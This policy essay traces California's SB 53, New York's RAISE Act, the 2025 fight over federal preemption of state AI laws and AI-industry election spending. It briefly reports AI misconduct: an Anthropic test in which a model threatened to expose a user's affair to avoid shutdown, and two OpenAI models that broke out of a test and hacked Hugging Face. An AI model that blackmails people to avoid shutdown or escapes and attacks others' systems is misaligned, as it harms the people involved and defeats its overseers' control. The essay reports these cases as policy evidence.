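Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The maximum is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. Smaller developers also have duties under the law, but the penalty clause does not cover them. The fines are far smaller than SB 1047's, which rose with the cost of the model,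 but the state can impose them without any harm or imminent threat, which the final version of SB 1047 did not allow.

### What legislators took out

The bill became stricter before it was weakened. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed annual outside audits of whether large developers were following their own safety plans in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for a hearing on 16 July. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The committee based the idea on the working group's support for third-party assessment. It approved the bill despite renewed objections from technology groups (Bloomberg Law, *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition*, 2025).

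The audit requirement stayed in the bill for less than two months. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists it first among the provisions that legislators had cut or narrowed "to address opposition concerns". Legislators had also reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Companies would no longer have to publish risk assessments of models they used internally, and would instead give the state confidential summaries. A false statement would no longer break the law if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

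Other changes made the bill stricter. Legislators lowered the casualty threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and required smaller frontier developers to make some basic disclosures.

It is unclear who asked for each cut. Technology trade associations were the main declared opponents, and the committee's wording suggests most of the concessions were for them. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team over the whistleblower rules because they feared bad publicity and the loss of trade secrets. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, said the final changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He also said Anthropic had provided "technical assistance" and Wiener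 had talked to the trade association TechNet. Wiener's office declined to give the newspaper the reasons for particular edits or the names of those involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters to legislative committees but no direct correspondence with Wiener.

### Anthropic, the working group or the veto?

The table compares the main provisions with what Anthropic wrote in 2024 and what the working group advised. Anthropic's requests come from its July 2024 letter on SB 1047, except for the comment on audits, which Amodei made that August.

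| Subject | Anthropic, 2024 | Working group, 2025 | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the safety framework | Company decides | More openness about safety practices | Company decides, but must give specific detail | Company decides, with less detail |
| Incident reports | 15 days | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for users | 15 days | 15 days, for fewer kinds of incident |
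| Outside audits | Worried about binding rules for auditors | Favoured third-party assessment | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Whistleblowers | Direct employees only | Broader protection | Employees and contractors | Employees in safety roles |
| Changes to the thresholds | State may only raise them | Should be easy to revise | Attorney General can change the definition of a large developer | Only the legislature can change them |
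| Liability for harm | Quality of the framework counts in court | Not among its main principles | None added | None added |

SB 53 as enacted is close to Anthropic's 2024 letter in several ways. Companies choose their own safeguards, and the state can punish them for lying about their safety frameworks or failing to follow them. The law creates no new regulator like SB 1047's Frontier Model Division. Its fines are also closer to what Anthropic wanted than those in the final SB 1047, because Anthropic had been willing to let the state penalise dishonesty even when nobody was in danger.

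SB 53 differs from Anthropic's 2024 plan mainly on liability. The plan relied on the threat of lawsuits after a disaster to make companies write good frameworks, but SB 53 creates no new liability for harms caused by AI, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. Although victims can still sue under existing law, SB 53 does not direct courts to consider the quality of a framework. A company with a poor framework can therefore comply fully if it publishes and follows it. Amodei warned in August 2024 that transparency alone would let companies announce very weak practices.

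Newsom's veto of SB 1047 probably did more than Anthropic to keep liability out of SB 53. SB 1047's supporters had lacked the votes to override a veto, so Wiener needed a bill that the governor would sign. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* called liability the most controversial part of SB 1047, which made it an obvious part to drop. Adam Billen of Encode testified that the last amendments resulted from talks with Newsom's administration and other stakeholders (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). When the Governor of California (2025) announced the signing, Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation".

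Newsom's stated reason for the veto explains much less. He had objected to regulating only the largest and most expensive models, yet he signed a law with the same 10^26 compute threshold and an additional revenue test. Only the law's whistleblower rules cover less powerful models, and they apply just to companies that have also trained a frontier model.

Most of the subjects in the law came from the working group, whose main recommendations included disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The September cuts did not come from the group, and several went against its advice. It had also cautioned against using company size to decide whom to regulate, because small developers can build influential and potentially risky models.

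Anthropic may have supplied some of SB 53's details. It had asked for a 15-day reporting deadline in 2024, and the July version of the bill already included one, before legislators made concessions to opponents. A drafter could have chosen the same round number independently. The revenue test may also have come from Anthropic, which published a proposal for a transparency law on 7 July 2025 that suggested a cut-off of about $100 million in annual revenue, among other measures. Nine days later, the Assembly committee proposed the same figure, saying it wanted to avoid overburdening startups. The later increase to $500 million exempted more companies than Anthropic's proposal would have.

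The veto seems to have limited how strict the law could be, and the working group gave Wiener politically safe subjects. Anthropic's influence was probably real but smaller. It began before 2025, because the company's safety policy had helped make published frameworks normal in the industry.

### What the endorsement could have changed

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after legislators last amended it, so the endorsement came too late to change the text. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Assembly's privacy committee approved the bill 12 to 1 on 11 September, the full Assembly passed it 59 to 7 the next day, and the Senate agreed 29 to 8 on 13 September. The bill could have lost 18 of its supporters in the Assembly and eight in the Senate and still passed, so it almost certainly did not need Anthropic's endorsement.

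Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 may have mattered more to Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 after it passed both chambers comfortably. Anthropic was the first large AI company to back SB 53, according to KQED, and its support gave him some evidence that a developer subject to the law could accept it. But his administration had already helped negotiate the text, so he would probably have signed the bill anyway.

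Anthropic had a better opportunity to influence the bill in private. The San Francisco Public Press cites a Politico report that Wiener wrote to several AI companies asking for suggestions after the working group's report came out. Anthropic's "technical assistance" could have been anything from correcting a definition to asking for a major concession.

Anthropic's endorsement gives some indication of what the company wanted. It said that future rules should require developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changes. Legislators had just simplified the disclosures and removed the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a large developer. Anthropic seems unlikely to have asked for those cuts, since three days later it listed the same subjects as areas for improvement. But it did not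 say that it wanted audits or protection for contractors restored, and it had raised concerns about both in 2024.

In a separate letter to the Assembly committee, Anthropic praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also argued that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. This is the best argument for a law that mostly requires what careful companies already do. If four developers publish their risk assessments and a fifth saves time by not doing so, the other four have a reason to stop. The law removes the fifth developer's advantage, but all five could still make their assessments less thorough.

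Amodei recalls that Wiener had to keep compromising until a large company besides Anthropic became neutral, which suggests that Anthropic's role in 2025 was fairly small. The public record is consistent with this: Wiener made the biggest concessions before Anthropic endorsed the bill, and OpenAI, Google and Meta were all absent from the September list of registered opponents. At the 11 September hearing, Assembly member Diane Dixon asked Wiener why the large platforms had not taken a position. He replied that he could not speak for them, but said the trade associations had acknowledged his work on the bill. If Amodei is right, Anthropic's support was useful but could not by itself protect the audits or the larger fines.

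### OpenAI, Meta, Google and the trade associations

OpenAI tried to limit the bill without formally opposing it. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote to Newsom on 11 August in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). He asked California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European Union's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane argued that this would avoid duplication and that a state could not carry out tests requiring sensitive information and national security expertise. He also warned against burdening American companies while Chinese competitors ignored state law.

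The European option was stricter than SB 53 in some ways, since the Code requires outside evaluation and has shorter deadlines for the most serious incidents. However, companies send their European safety reports to a regulator, whereas SB 53 makes them publish frameworks and summaries. In his letter, Lehane also proposed counting a developer as compliant when it signed the Code, and did not say what would happen if the developer later broke it. The federal option could have been weaker still, since he did not specify what an agreement would have to contain.

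OpenAI got a small part of what it asked for. The enacted law lets the Office of Emergency Services accept federal rules in place of California's, but only for incident reporting and only if they are at least as strict. The committee's September analysis mentions this option, but its mid-July description of the bill does not. This timing makes OpenAI's influence plausible, although others may have asked for the same thing. The evidence is about as strong as the evidence linking Anthropic to the 15-day deadline. This suggests that a company could affect the bill without supporting it.

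Meta was friendlier than it had been in 2024. Its spokesman Jim Cullinan said that the company wanted regulation that balanced guardrails with innovation and that he saw SB 53 as "a step in that direction", according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*. Google took no public position.

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would still oppose the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, and argued that a $1 million fine for a paperwork error was excessive. They considered the new whistleblower rules unnecessary because existing law covered AI workers. They feared that hackers or foreign governments could steal the confidential risk summaries from the state.

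Their objection to the revenue threshold was more surprising. They said the law should cover small developers of powerful models as well, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. They could quote the working group in support. Extending the full duties to small companies might have improved safety, but it would also have made the bill much easier to attack as a threat to startups. (A later section examines the cost to smaller firms.)

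Another association, the Chamber of Progress, complained about a $100 million threshold for computing costs, although the September text did not contain one. The committee had warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments. Letters to legislators may therefore not reflect the senders' views of the final text.

KQED headlined its report on the signing *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The headline fairly describes the September cuts but is less fair to the law as a whole, since the trade associations would have preferred fewer duties and California previously had no such law.

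### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still going through California's. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored the New York bill. Like SB 53, it required large developers to have safety plans, but it was stricter in other ways. Companies had 72 hours to report a safety incident and could be fined up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. State officials could also read most of what companies redacted from their published plans.

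RAISE's definition of an incident was broader too. In New York, developers would have had to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had been hurt, as long as the theft was clear evidence of an increased risk of serious harm. SB 53 does not require a report until the theft leads to death or injury. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute told the San Francisco Public Press that stolen weights should be "a huge, huge red flag", because they make the entire model insecure. With the weights, a thief can retrain a model to remove its safeguards.

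Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote on X in June 2025 that the company had no official position on the RAISE Act, but he criticised the bill as too broad and worried that large fines could threaten smaller companies. Gounardes told TechCrunch that this criticism was mistaken because he had written the bill to exclude small companies. Anthropic now lists RAISE among the laws it has advocated for. The company may have changed its mind, or the bill may have changed enough to satisfy it.

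The RAISE Act changed in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, who had a strong position because a New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature later amends it. According to City & State New York reporting summarised by the San Francisco Public Press, Hochul sent legislators a draft that replaced the whole bill with language taken almost word for word from SB 53. OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political group funded partly by OpenAI's president, had lobbied her to align the two laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* noted that Newsom had also presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it.

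Gounardes and Bores resisted a complete replacement, and Hochul signed a compromise in December 2025. The San Francisco Public Press wrote that the two legislators had preserved the bill's stronger accountability and liability provisions. This seems too generous, because the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, the same as in California. The main duties now apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, also as in California. New York will rely on its existing labour law to protect whistleblowers. That law covers company employees who reasonably believe there is a substantial and specific danger to the public, whether or not they work in safety jobs.

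The RAISE Act kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident after a developer learns of it, while SB 53 allows 15 days. Anthropic, which had objected to the 72-hour deadline in SB 1047, got the 15 days it wanted in California. That will be much less useful once RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027, because a company that operates in both states will have to be ready to meet New York's shorter deadline for incidents that both laws cover. The Paypers, a news site about payments, reported in November 2026 that New York had opened registration for large developers.

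There is better evidence that OpenAI influenced the final version of RAISE than that Anthropic did. OpenAI reportedly lobbied for a text closer to SB 53, and Hochul proposed one. The lower fines also addressed Clark's complaint, but Anthropic was one of many critics. Anthropic may have affected RAISE more through any influence it had on SB 53, since Hochul used that law as her model. The same is true of everyone else who shaped SB 53, including the trade associations that pushed for weaker penalties.

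### The first year of compliance

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 came in February 2026, less than six weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high. The Midas Project said the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods.

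Because OpenAI wrote the rule at issue under SB 53, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that the company had misread its own document. A regulator that wrote its own rules could settle such a disagreement by explaining what it meant. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, so the Midas Project and other outside groups cannot bring the case. A developer can also remove an ambiguity by publishing a revised framework and its reasons for the change, which might make the rule clearer or simply weaker.

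The break-in at Hugging Face by two OpenAI models in July 2026 exposed a different weakness, because OpenAI probably had no duty under SB 53 to report it to California. The law required a report of this loss of control only if it caused death or injury, led to harm on a catastrophic scale, or involved the kind of deception that the law describes. The July 2025 version of the bill also covered a loss of control that damaged property or cost someone money, so it might have required a report if Hugging Face had suffered either harm. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature first passed would more clearly have applied, since a model that breaks out of a test and hacks another company is evidence of increased risk.

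The public has little other information about how well the law is working. California's public records law does not cover incident reports, summaries of internal risks or whistleblower reports under SB 53. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both summaries will be anonymized, so readers may learn that several serious incidents occurred but not which companies were responsible. The Department of Technology must give the legislature its first recommendations on updating the law's thresholds by January 2027.

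OpenAI's public position has changed considerably since its 2025 letter. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) welcomed the laws in California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a common national baseline. A month later, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted California to go further.

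By then California was reconsidering independent checks. The state Senate had passed SB 813, a bill on AI safety standards and a commission to oversee them, by 31 votes to 7, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). In September 2026, Nair (2026) reported on the news site Forkast that OpenAI had endorsed SB 813 and a separate bill setting standards for AI auditors. Nair described SB 813 as requiring independent risk assessments. OpenAI was asking Newsom to sign both bills a year after legislators had dropped the audits from SB 53 to satisfy the industry.

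## The 2025 fight over federal preemption and the election spending that followed

In the spring of 2025, while legislators in California and New York were working on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, Congress came close to making both unenforceable. House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to President Donald Trump's main tax and spending bill, which the House passed by a single vote in May. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Anthropic had opposed the moratorium publicly and privately. Supporters of preemption tried again that winter, and by 2026 both sides were spending tens of millions of dollars on politics.

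### What the moratorium would have done

The House text would have barred states and local governments from enforcing any law that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that helped companies deploy AI and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. A state could still have prosecuted someone who used a chatbot to commit fraud, because fraud is illegal with or without AI, but it could not have enforced a law that required only AI developers to publish safety frameworks.

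The ban covered existing and future laws. The watchdog group Public Citizen estimated that it would override more than 200 state laws, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, a newsletter article written as the Senate began voting. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported nearly 100 state AI laws in force. Congress has often replaced differing state rules with a national one, as it did for trucking in 1994, but the moratorium offered no national rule, which Obsolete described as almost without precedent.

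The moratorium's sponsors put it in the budget bill because the Senate can pass such a bill by a simple majority, while most others need 60 votes. But every provision in a budget bill must affect the federal budget, and the Senate's parliamentarian decides which ones qualify. A ban on state laws doesn't obviously affect the budget. On 5 June, the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, published a version that tied the moratorium to $500 million of new grants for broadband networks. The parliamentarian accepted it, which surprised lobbyists on both sides.

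Tying the moratorium to grants changed which states it would affect. In the last versions, a state that took any of the new $500 million had to stop enforcing its AI laws or risk its share of a $42.5 billion broadband fund. A state that refused the new money could keep its laws. Obsolete calculated that Montana's share of the broadband fund equalled 22 per cent of the state's budget, while New York's share, similar in size, equalled 0.3 per cent. Small rural states would therefore have been under the most pressure to accept, but the industry worried most about California and New York, which could probably have afforded to refuse.

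Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who opposed the moratorium, agreed on a compromise with Cruz on the last weekend of June. The deal shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. However, to qualify for the exemption, a law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, concluded that the wording did not seem to protect the laws it was meant to exempt and would lead to a lot of litigation. For example, a company could have argued in court that a state's rules on chatbots for children were too burdensome to qualify.

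Blackburn withdrew from the deal a day later. She said the language could let Big Tech continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives" (quoted in Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, then proposed removing the whole provision.

### Amodei's alternative

The New York Times published an article by Dario Amodei on the day Cruz's committee released its text. Amodei called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument", as The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reported, but he said the motives behind it were understandable and shared the worry about inconsistent state laws. He objected that Congress would stop the states from acting while having no plan to act itself.

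Amodei began with one of Anthropic's own tests, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. In an invented scenario, the company's newest model threatened to reveal a user's affair if the user shut it down. Amodei used the example to argue that developers need to look for such behaviour and tell the public what they find.

Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* (2025) summarised Amodei's alternative to the ban as a federal transparency standard that Congress and the White House would design together. Frontier developers would have to publish their policies for testing models, their plans for reducing catastrophic risks and the steps they took before each release. He acknowledged that Anthropic already did this and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies, but he wanted a law because companies might become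 less open as their models grew more powerful.

The article also said that such a federal standard could supersede state laws, and that state laws should meanwhile stick to transparency and avoid being too prescriptive. Amodei therefore opposed preemption without a federal rule, but would accept it in exchange for a fairly modest one. If Congress had adopted his plan and barred all stricter state rules, California could not have required the outside audits that SB 53 briefly included. By December 2026, Amodei preferred a federal floor, which states could exceed.

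*Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported on 30 May that Anthropic had also been privately urging members of Congress to vote against preemption, and that this had irritated White House officials. The article's sources were anonymous, but their account fits what Amodei published six days later.

### Where the other companies stood

Most of the industry had already asked for some form of preemption. Early in 2025, the White House invited comments on its planned AI strategy, and Obsolete compared the companies' responses. The table shows those requests alongside the companies' later positions on the moratorium.

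| Company | Request to the White House, early 2025 | On the moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preemption, with a "purely voluntary" national framework | Its head of global affairs backed preemption in public |
| Google | Preemption and a national framework focused on security and innovation | Reportedly used a lobbyist who pushed for it |
| Meta | Preemption of state laws that conflicted with the administration's agenda | Reportedly used the same lobbyist, and had funded a group that advertised for it |
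| Microsoft | Did not mention preemption | Reportedly used the same lobbyist |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | A federal law overriding state limits on model development | Reportedly the main force behind the idea |
| Anthropic | Did not mention preemption | Opposed it |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that some regulation was still necessary but that a patchwork of state laws "would probably be a real mess". He doubted that rules that took lawmakers years to write could keep up with the technology. As with SB 1047, OpenAI and Anthropic both preferred federal rules but disagreed about what states should do without them.

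The larger companies may have been less enthusiastic about the moratorium than its investor supporters. An anonymous lobbyist who opposed it told Obsolete that these companies all wanted a blanket ban but feared that asking for one would look greedy, while Andreessen Horowitz simply asked. But Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) described the moratorium as the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, which suggests that they were actively involved.

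Anthropic's record was not entirely consistent. Anthropic belonged to the trade association TechNet, along with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, and TechNet had suggested a moratorium on state laws about frontier models until national standards existed. That proposal was narrower than the House ban and closer to Amodei's position, since it would have ended once Congress acted. But it did not require Congress to act, so the moratorium could have lasted indefinitely.

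### Why the Senate dropped it

Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats, so the amendment to remove the moratorium needed only four Republican votes if every Democrat and allied independent supported it. Before the compromise, Blackburn had asked the majority leader to remove the provision, in a letter that Rand Paul and Josh Hawley reportedly also signed. Two other Republicans had expressed concerns. Susan Collins of Maine later co-sponsored the amendment, according to Inside Privacy, bringing the likely Republican votes to four, so Blackburn's decision to leave the deal was close to decisive.

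The narrow House margin also gave opponents leverage. The bill had passed the House by one vote and had to return there if the Senate changed it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for it, said she would oppose it if it still contained the moratorium. She would have come under heavy pressure to give way, but party leaders could easily avoid the risk by removing the provision.

Many state Republicans also opposed the moratorium. Inside Privacy counted 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among its opponents, along with legislators from all 50 states. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators valued their states' existing AI laws and did not want to risk popular internet grants. Blackburn's state, Tennessee, passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, which helps explain her concern for "creators". Children's safety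 groups and the conservative Heritage Foundation also campaigned against the moratorium.

The final push came from populist conservatives. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) describes how the activist Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's show and urged viewers to call their senators about "AI amnesty" for Big Tech. Davis also texted Trump, asking him to stay neutral. He told The Verge that 3,000 people had contacted senators 9,000 times, and that he and his allies had offered to support Blackburn if she abandoned the compromise. Davis had an interest in exaggerating his part, but Adam Thierer, the policy analyst who had first proposed a moratorium and was on the losing side, also thought that Republican hostility to Big Tech had made the difference.

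The 99–1 result overstates how many senators objected. After the compromise failed, Cruz himself urged the Senate to remove the provision, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Senators who had been willing to accept the moratorium had no reason to vote for an unpopular measure that was about to lose. The earlier count of four or five Republican opponents is a better guide to how close the contest was.

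None of these accounts credits Anthropic. AP mentions "some tech companies" near the end of a list of opponents, without naming any. Hendrix lists consumer groups, unions, civil rights groups, faith groups and state officials. Most of the opponents' public arguments had little to do with Anthropic's main concern. The Markup (2025) reported that Republican opponents talked about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell mentioned robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving vehicles. Greene, who warned about "skynet and the rise of the machines", was an exception.

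Anthropic's lobbying might have helped keep some Democrats opposed to the moratorium or reassured an undecided office, and its private meetings would leave little record. But Democrats were likely to oppose the moratorium anyway, and the Republicans who decided the matter were suspicious of technology companies and unlikely to be persuaded by one. The moratorium would almost certainly have failed without Anthropic's lobbying. Still, this is one of the clearer cases in which the company resisted a weaker rule that most of its competitors wanted, and doing so somewhat hurt its relations with the government.

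### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again in Congress in November 2025. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, considered adding it to the defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes every year and few members want to block. Trump endorsed the idea in a social media post calling for one federal standard. State attorneys general from both parties again wrote to object. In early December Scalise acknowledged that the defence bill was not the right place for preemption, and Congress passed the bill without it.

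Preemption was harder to pass than it had been in June because a defence bill needs 60 votes in the Senate. Even a united Republican party would have needed seven Democrats, and the June vote had already shown that the party was not united. These obstacles are enough to explain the result without any effort by an AI company.

Trump turned to an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which he signed on 11 December. A president cannot cancel a state law by order. Only Congress can preempt it, or an agency using powers that Congress has given it, and a court can strike it down. The order therefore told federal agencies to put pressure on the states in several ways:

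- The Attorney General was to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, for example on the ground that they interfered with commerce between states.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and, as far as federal law allowed, deny the states concerned some of their remaining broadband money.
- Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants.
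- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones.
- Trump's advisers were to draft a preemption law for Congress.

The order exempted state laws on child safety, data centres and computing infrastructure, and state governments' own use of AI, but only from the law that Trump's advisers were to draft. The exemptions did not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one. They also did not cover laws on catastrophic risk, such as SB 53 and RAISE. An earlier draft that leaked in November had criticised SB 53 directly, while the signed version used a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination as its example.

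A lawsuit against SB 53 would have faced a difficult precedent. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law banning the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A state law is not unconstitutional merely because out-of-state companies must change their practices. A claim that compulsory disclosure violates free speech might be stronger, but a court would still have to decide it law by law.

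Despite the order, Hochul signed the RAISE Act later in December, and SB 53 took effect as planned. Informal pressure also failed in at least one Republican state. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), in early 2026 the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, to drop an AI transparency bill. He later criticised AI money while campaigning for the state Senate, and won.

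Anthropic was trying to repair its relations with the administration during these months. In October, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture, a charge that a later section examines. Amodei (2025) replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, stressing how strongly he agreed with Vice President JD Vance's recent comments on AI. In December, Amodei met administration officials and senators from both parties in Washington, and a spokesperson told Semafor that the company agreed with Trump on the importance of winning the AI race.

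Despite the conciliatory tone, Anthropic had not accepted preemption. In February 2026, it announced a gift to a political group that it expected, among other things, to oppose preempting state laws "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards" (Anthropic, 2026). This condition was firmer than the one in Amodei's newspaper article, which required only a transparency standard much like existing company practice.

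### Two networks of political money

The investors and executives who wanted preemption had started to organise soon after the Senate vote. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but they must report their donors and may not coordinate with candidates. The network supports a single federal rulebook that would override stricter state laws, and it has one arm for each party. It copied its model from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to reward friendly candidates and punish hostile ones.

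The network claims to have raised more than its election filings show. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that the network claimed to have raised more than $140 million. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker based on the filings, shows $80.8 million raised and $37.3 million spent on campaigning for or against candidates. Some of the difference may be money given to Build American AI, an affiliated non-profit that does not have to name its donors.

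Nearly all the disclosed money came from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave $12.5 million each in September 2025. The tracker records the Brockmans' gifts as personal, though news reports often treat Leading the Future as OpenAI's political arm. In October 2026, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

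Public First formed a few months later to oppose it. It has a similar structure, with a super PAC for each party and a non-profit, Public First Action, which can also keep its donors secret. Anthropic announced its first $20 million gift to the non-profit on 12 February 2026 and the second on 21 July. In the first announcement, Anthropic wrote about supporting public education about AI but did not mention elections. It did not say until the second that neither gift could be used to influence them.

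This restriction is probably real, but it limits election spending less than it seems to. By the end of June, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of that, and other donors had given about $60 million. Between April and June, the non-profit passed nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, its super PAC for Democrats, according to filings cited in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The other donors could easily have supplied that sum, but a group that receives $20 million for education can spend more of its other money on elections.

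Six people at Anthropic gave about $3.15 million directly to the super PACs, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. This included $1 million in May from Amodei, the company's chief executive. Most of the rest arrived between 8 and 11 June. The lead super PAC transferred $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC that quarter. Anthropic can therefore say that it did not pay for election campaigns, but Amodei and several employees helped pay for them.

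The tracker also describes Anthropic as the network's main source of funds. Anthropic's $40 million makes it the largest publicly known donor, but according to Public First Action's own figures, the company had given about a quarter of the total as of the end of June.

### The defeat of Alex Bores

Both networks spent more on the race for Congress in Manhattan's 12th district than on any other. Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly, was running for the seat, and Leading the Future had made him its first major target. In the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026, which would effectively decide the race, Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, who won 39 per cent of the vote.

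Published totals for the race differ because reporters counted different groups. The filings in the Citation Needed tracker show that Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Bores and Public First spent $13.2 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives almost the same combined figure, $21.3 million, from Sledge's own analysis of election records. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives $19 million in support of Bores, but that includes other groups that favour AI safety. By every count, AI-related groups supporting Bores outspent those opposing him.

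Leading the Future's target lost, and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* called the result one of the network's first victories in a competitive election. But Lasher was also the chosen successor of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him. Observers had expected him to win.

Lasher's views make it even harder to call the result a victory for lighter regulation. If the $8.2 million was meant to keep an advocate of AI safety law out of the seat, it failed. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, supported a pause in building data centres and promised to pursue much the same AI policies as Bores. In his victory speech, he told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from them.

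Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, argued that the attacks had helped Bores, who was polling in single digits before Leading the Future intervened and lost by only a few thousand votes. Calvin was not neutral, since Encode had campaigned for both SB 53 and RAISE. The attacks made Bores famous, but he also had $13.2 million of supportive advertising and months of ordinary campaigning, and nobody can tell from one vote count how much each of these mattered.

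Public First also did not get the result it paid for. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said Public First had wanted to show that it could elect a champion of AI regulation. More than half of the money its network had spent on candidates by October went to one who lost.

### What the election results can show

After the primary, both networks became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to competitive races in the general election. Campaign finance experts told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI and data centres had become. Stan reported that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. A high success rate in such seats is almost no evidence of influence, because candidates who are certain to win will do so with or without a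 super PAC's money.

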